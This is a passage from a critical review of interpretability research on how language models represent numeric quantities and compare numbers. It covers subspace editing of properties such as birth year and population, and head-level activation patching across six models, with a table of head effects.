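In the smaller model, an edit affects other properties almost as consistently as the one it targets. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that these properties may share a subspace that represents a generic range from small to large, which the model converts into a year or a height depending on the question. The larger model may combine such a subspace with more specific ones. They present this explanation as a hypothesis that needs more work.

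The figures are rough, because Heinzerling and Inui's correlations for population and longitude in the 13B model are too low to fit the spread they give around the average of 0.85. A rank correlation can also be as high for a tiny side effect as for a large one.

Even if the directions are specific, editing one should have some side effects, because the quantities themselves are related. Edits to birth year shifted answers about death year with a correlation of 0.68, which would be expected if the model's answers reflect how long people live. Latitude and population are also related, because more people live in the northern hemisphere.

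Editing a model's representation of a town's elevation could help show whether the edit acts through a generic direction from small to large or through knowledge of the world. Higher places tend to have fewer inhabitants, so if the model applies that knowledge, raising the elevation should lower its answer about population. If the direction is generic, its answers about elevation and population should both rise. Even then, the direction might affect only how the model recalls facts and not how it compares them.

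It is also unclear whether a shared direction would represent the number itself or its size relative to typical values of the same quantity. A push along the direction that moves a birth year by 100 years might move an elevation by 100 metres, or by an amount as large for elevations as 100 years is for birth years. Heinzerling and Inui leave this open. A direction for relative size could rank two mountains or two birth years, but couldn't place a year and an elevation on a common numerical scale.

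### The same question in six models

Different models might also solve the same comparison with different components. Bhardia and colleagues tested this with questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", which all six of their models answered with at least 98% accuracy. To find the important heads, they took a question whose answer is yes and patched the output of one head at a time into the same question with the numbers swapped. They then measured what share of the logit difference each patch restored.

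In Qwen2.5-3B, the same two heads in layer 24 had the largest effects for two-digit, four-digit and eight-digit numbers. The stronger head restored 0.27, 0.37 and 0.47 of the difference, respectively. The model appears to use the same components for numbers of different lengths, but Bhardia and colleagues didn't test whether the numbers also lie along a shared direction.

They conclude that Qwen models concentrate the comparison in one or two heads, while Llama and Gemma spread it more widely. Their results for four-digit numbers support this only in part:

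| Model | Effect of the strongest head | Effect of the second strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Gemma fits the description well, since no head has a large effect. But Llama's strongest head stands out from the rest more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The case that Llama differs from Qwen therefore depends mainly on timing, because Llama's yes and no prompts separate before the layer with its strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues judged the timing from plots of the first two principal components.

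Such a plot can show that information is present but can't rule it out, because the answer could lie along a direction in which the activations vary less. A trained probe might have found it earlier in the Qwen models too. Bhardia and colleagues also traced the routes between heads and neurons only in the Qwen models, because they didn't find clear enough starting points in the others, so there is no detailed circuit in Llama or Gemma for comparison. Some labels are also inconsistent. For example, the text names head 5 of layer 18 as the most important in Qwen2.5-7B, but the table of results lists head 15.

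They also pushed activations along the leading direction of each key head's output. The difference between the yes and no scores changed roughly in proportion to the size of the push, so each head seems to add to a running score rather than apply its own threshold. If there is a threshold on the gap between two numbers, it may come earlier, as it does in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the maximum task.

These heads may not carry the result of a comparison. In every pair of prompts, changing which number is larger also changes the answer from no to yes, so a head that carried the answer yes for any kind of question would produce the same results. Asking "Is 1923 < 1987?" would separate the two possibilities, because it reverses the answer to the original question but keeps the numbers in the same order. A head that carries the comparison should keep its output, while a head that carries the answer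 should change it.
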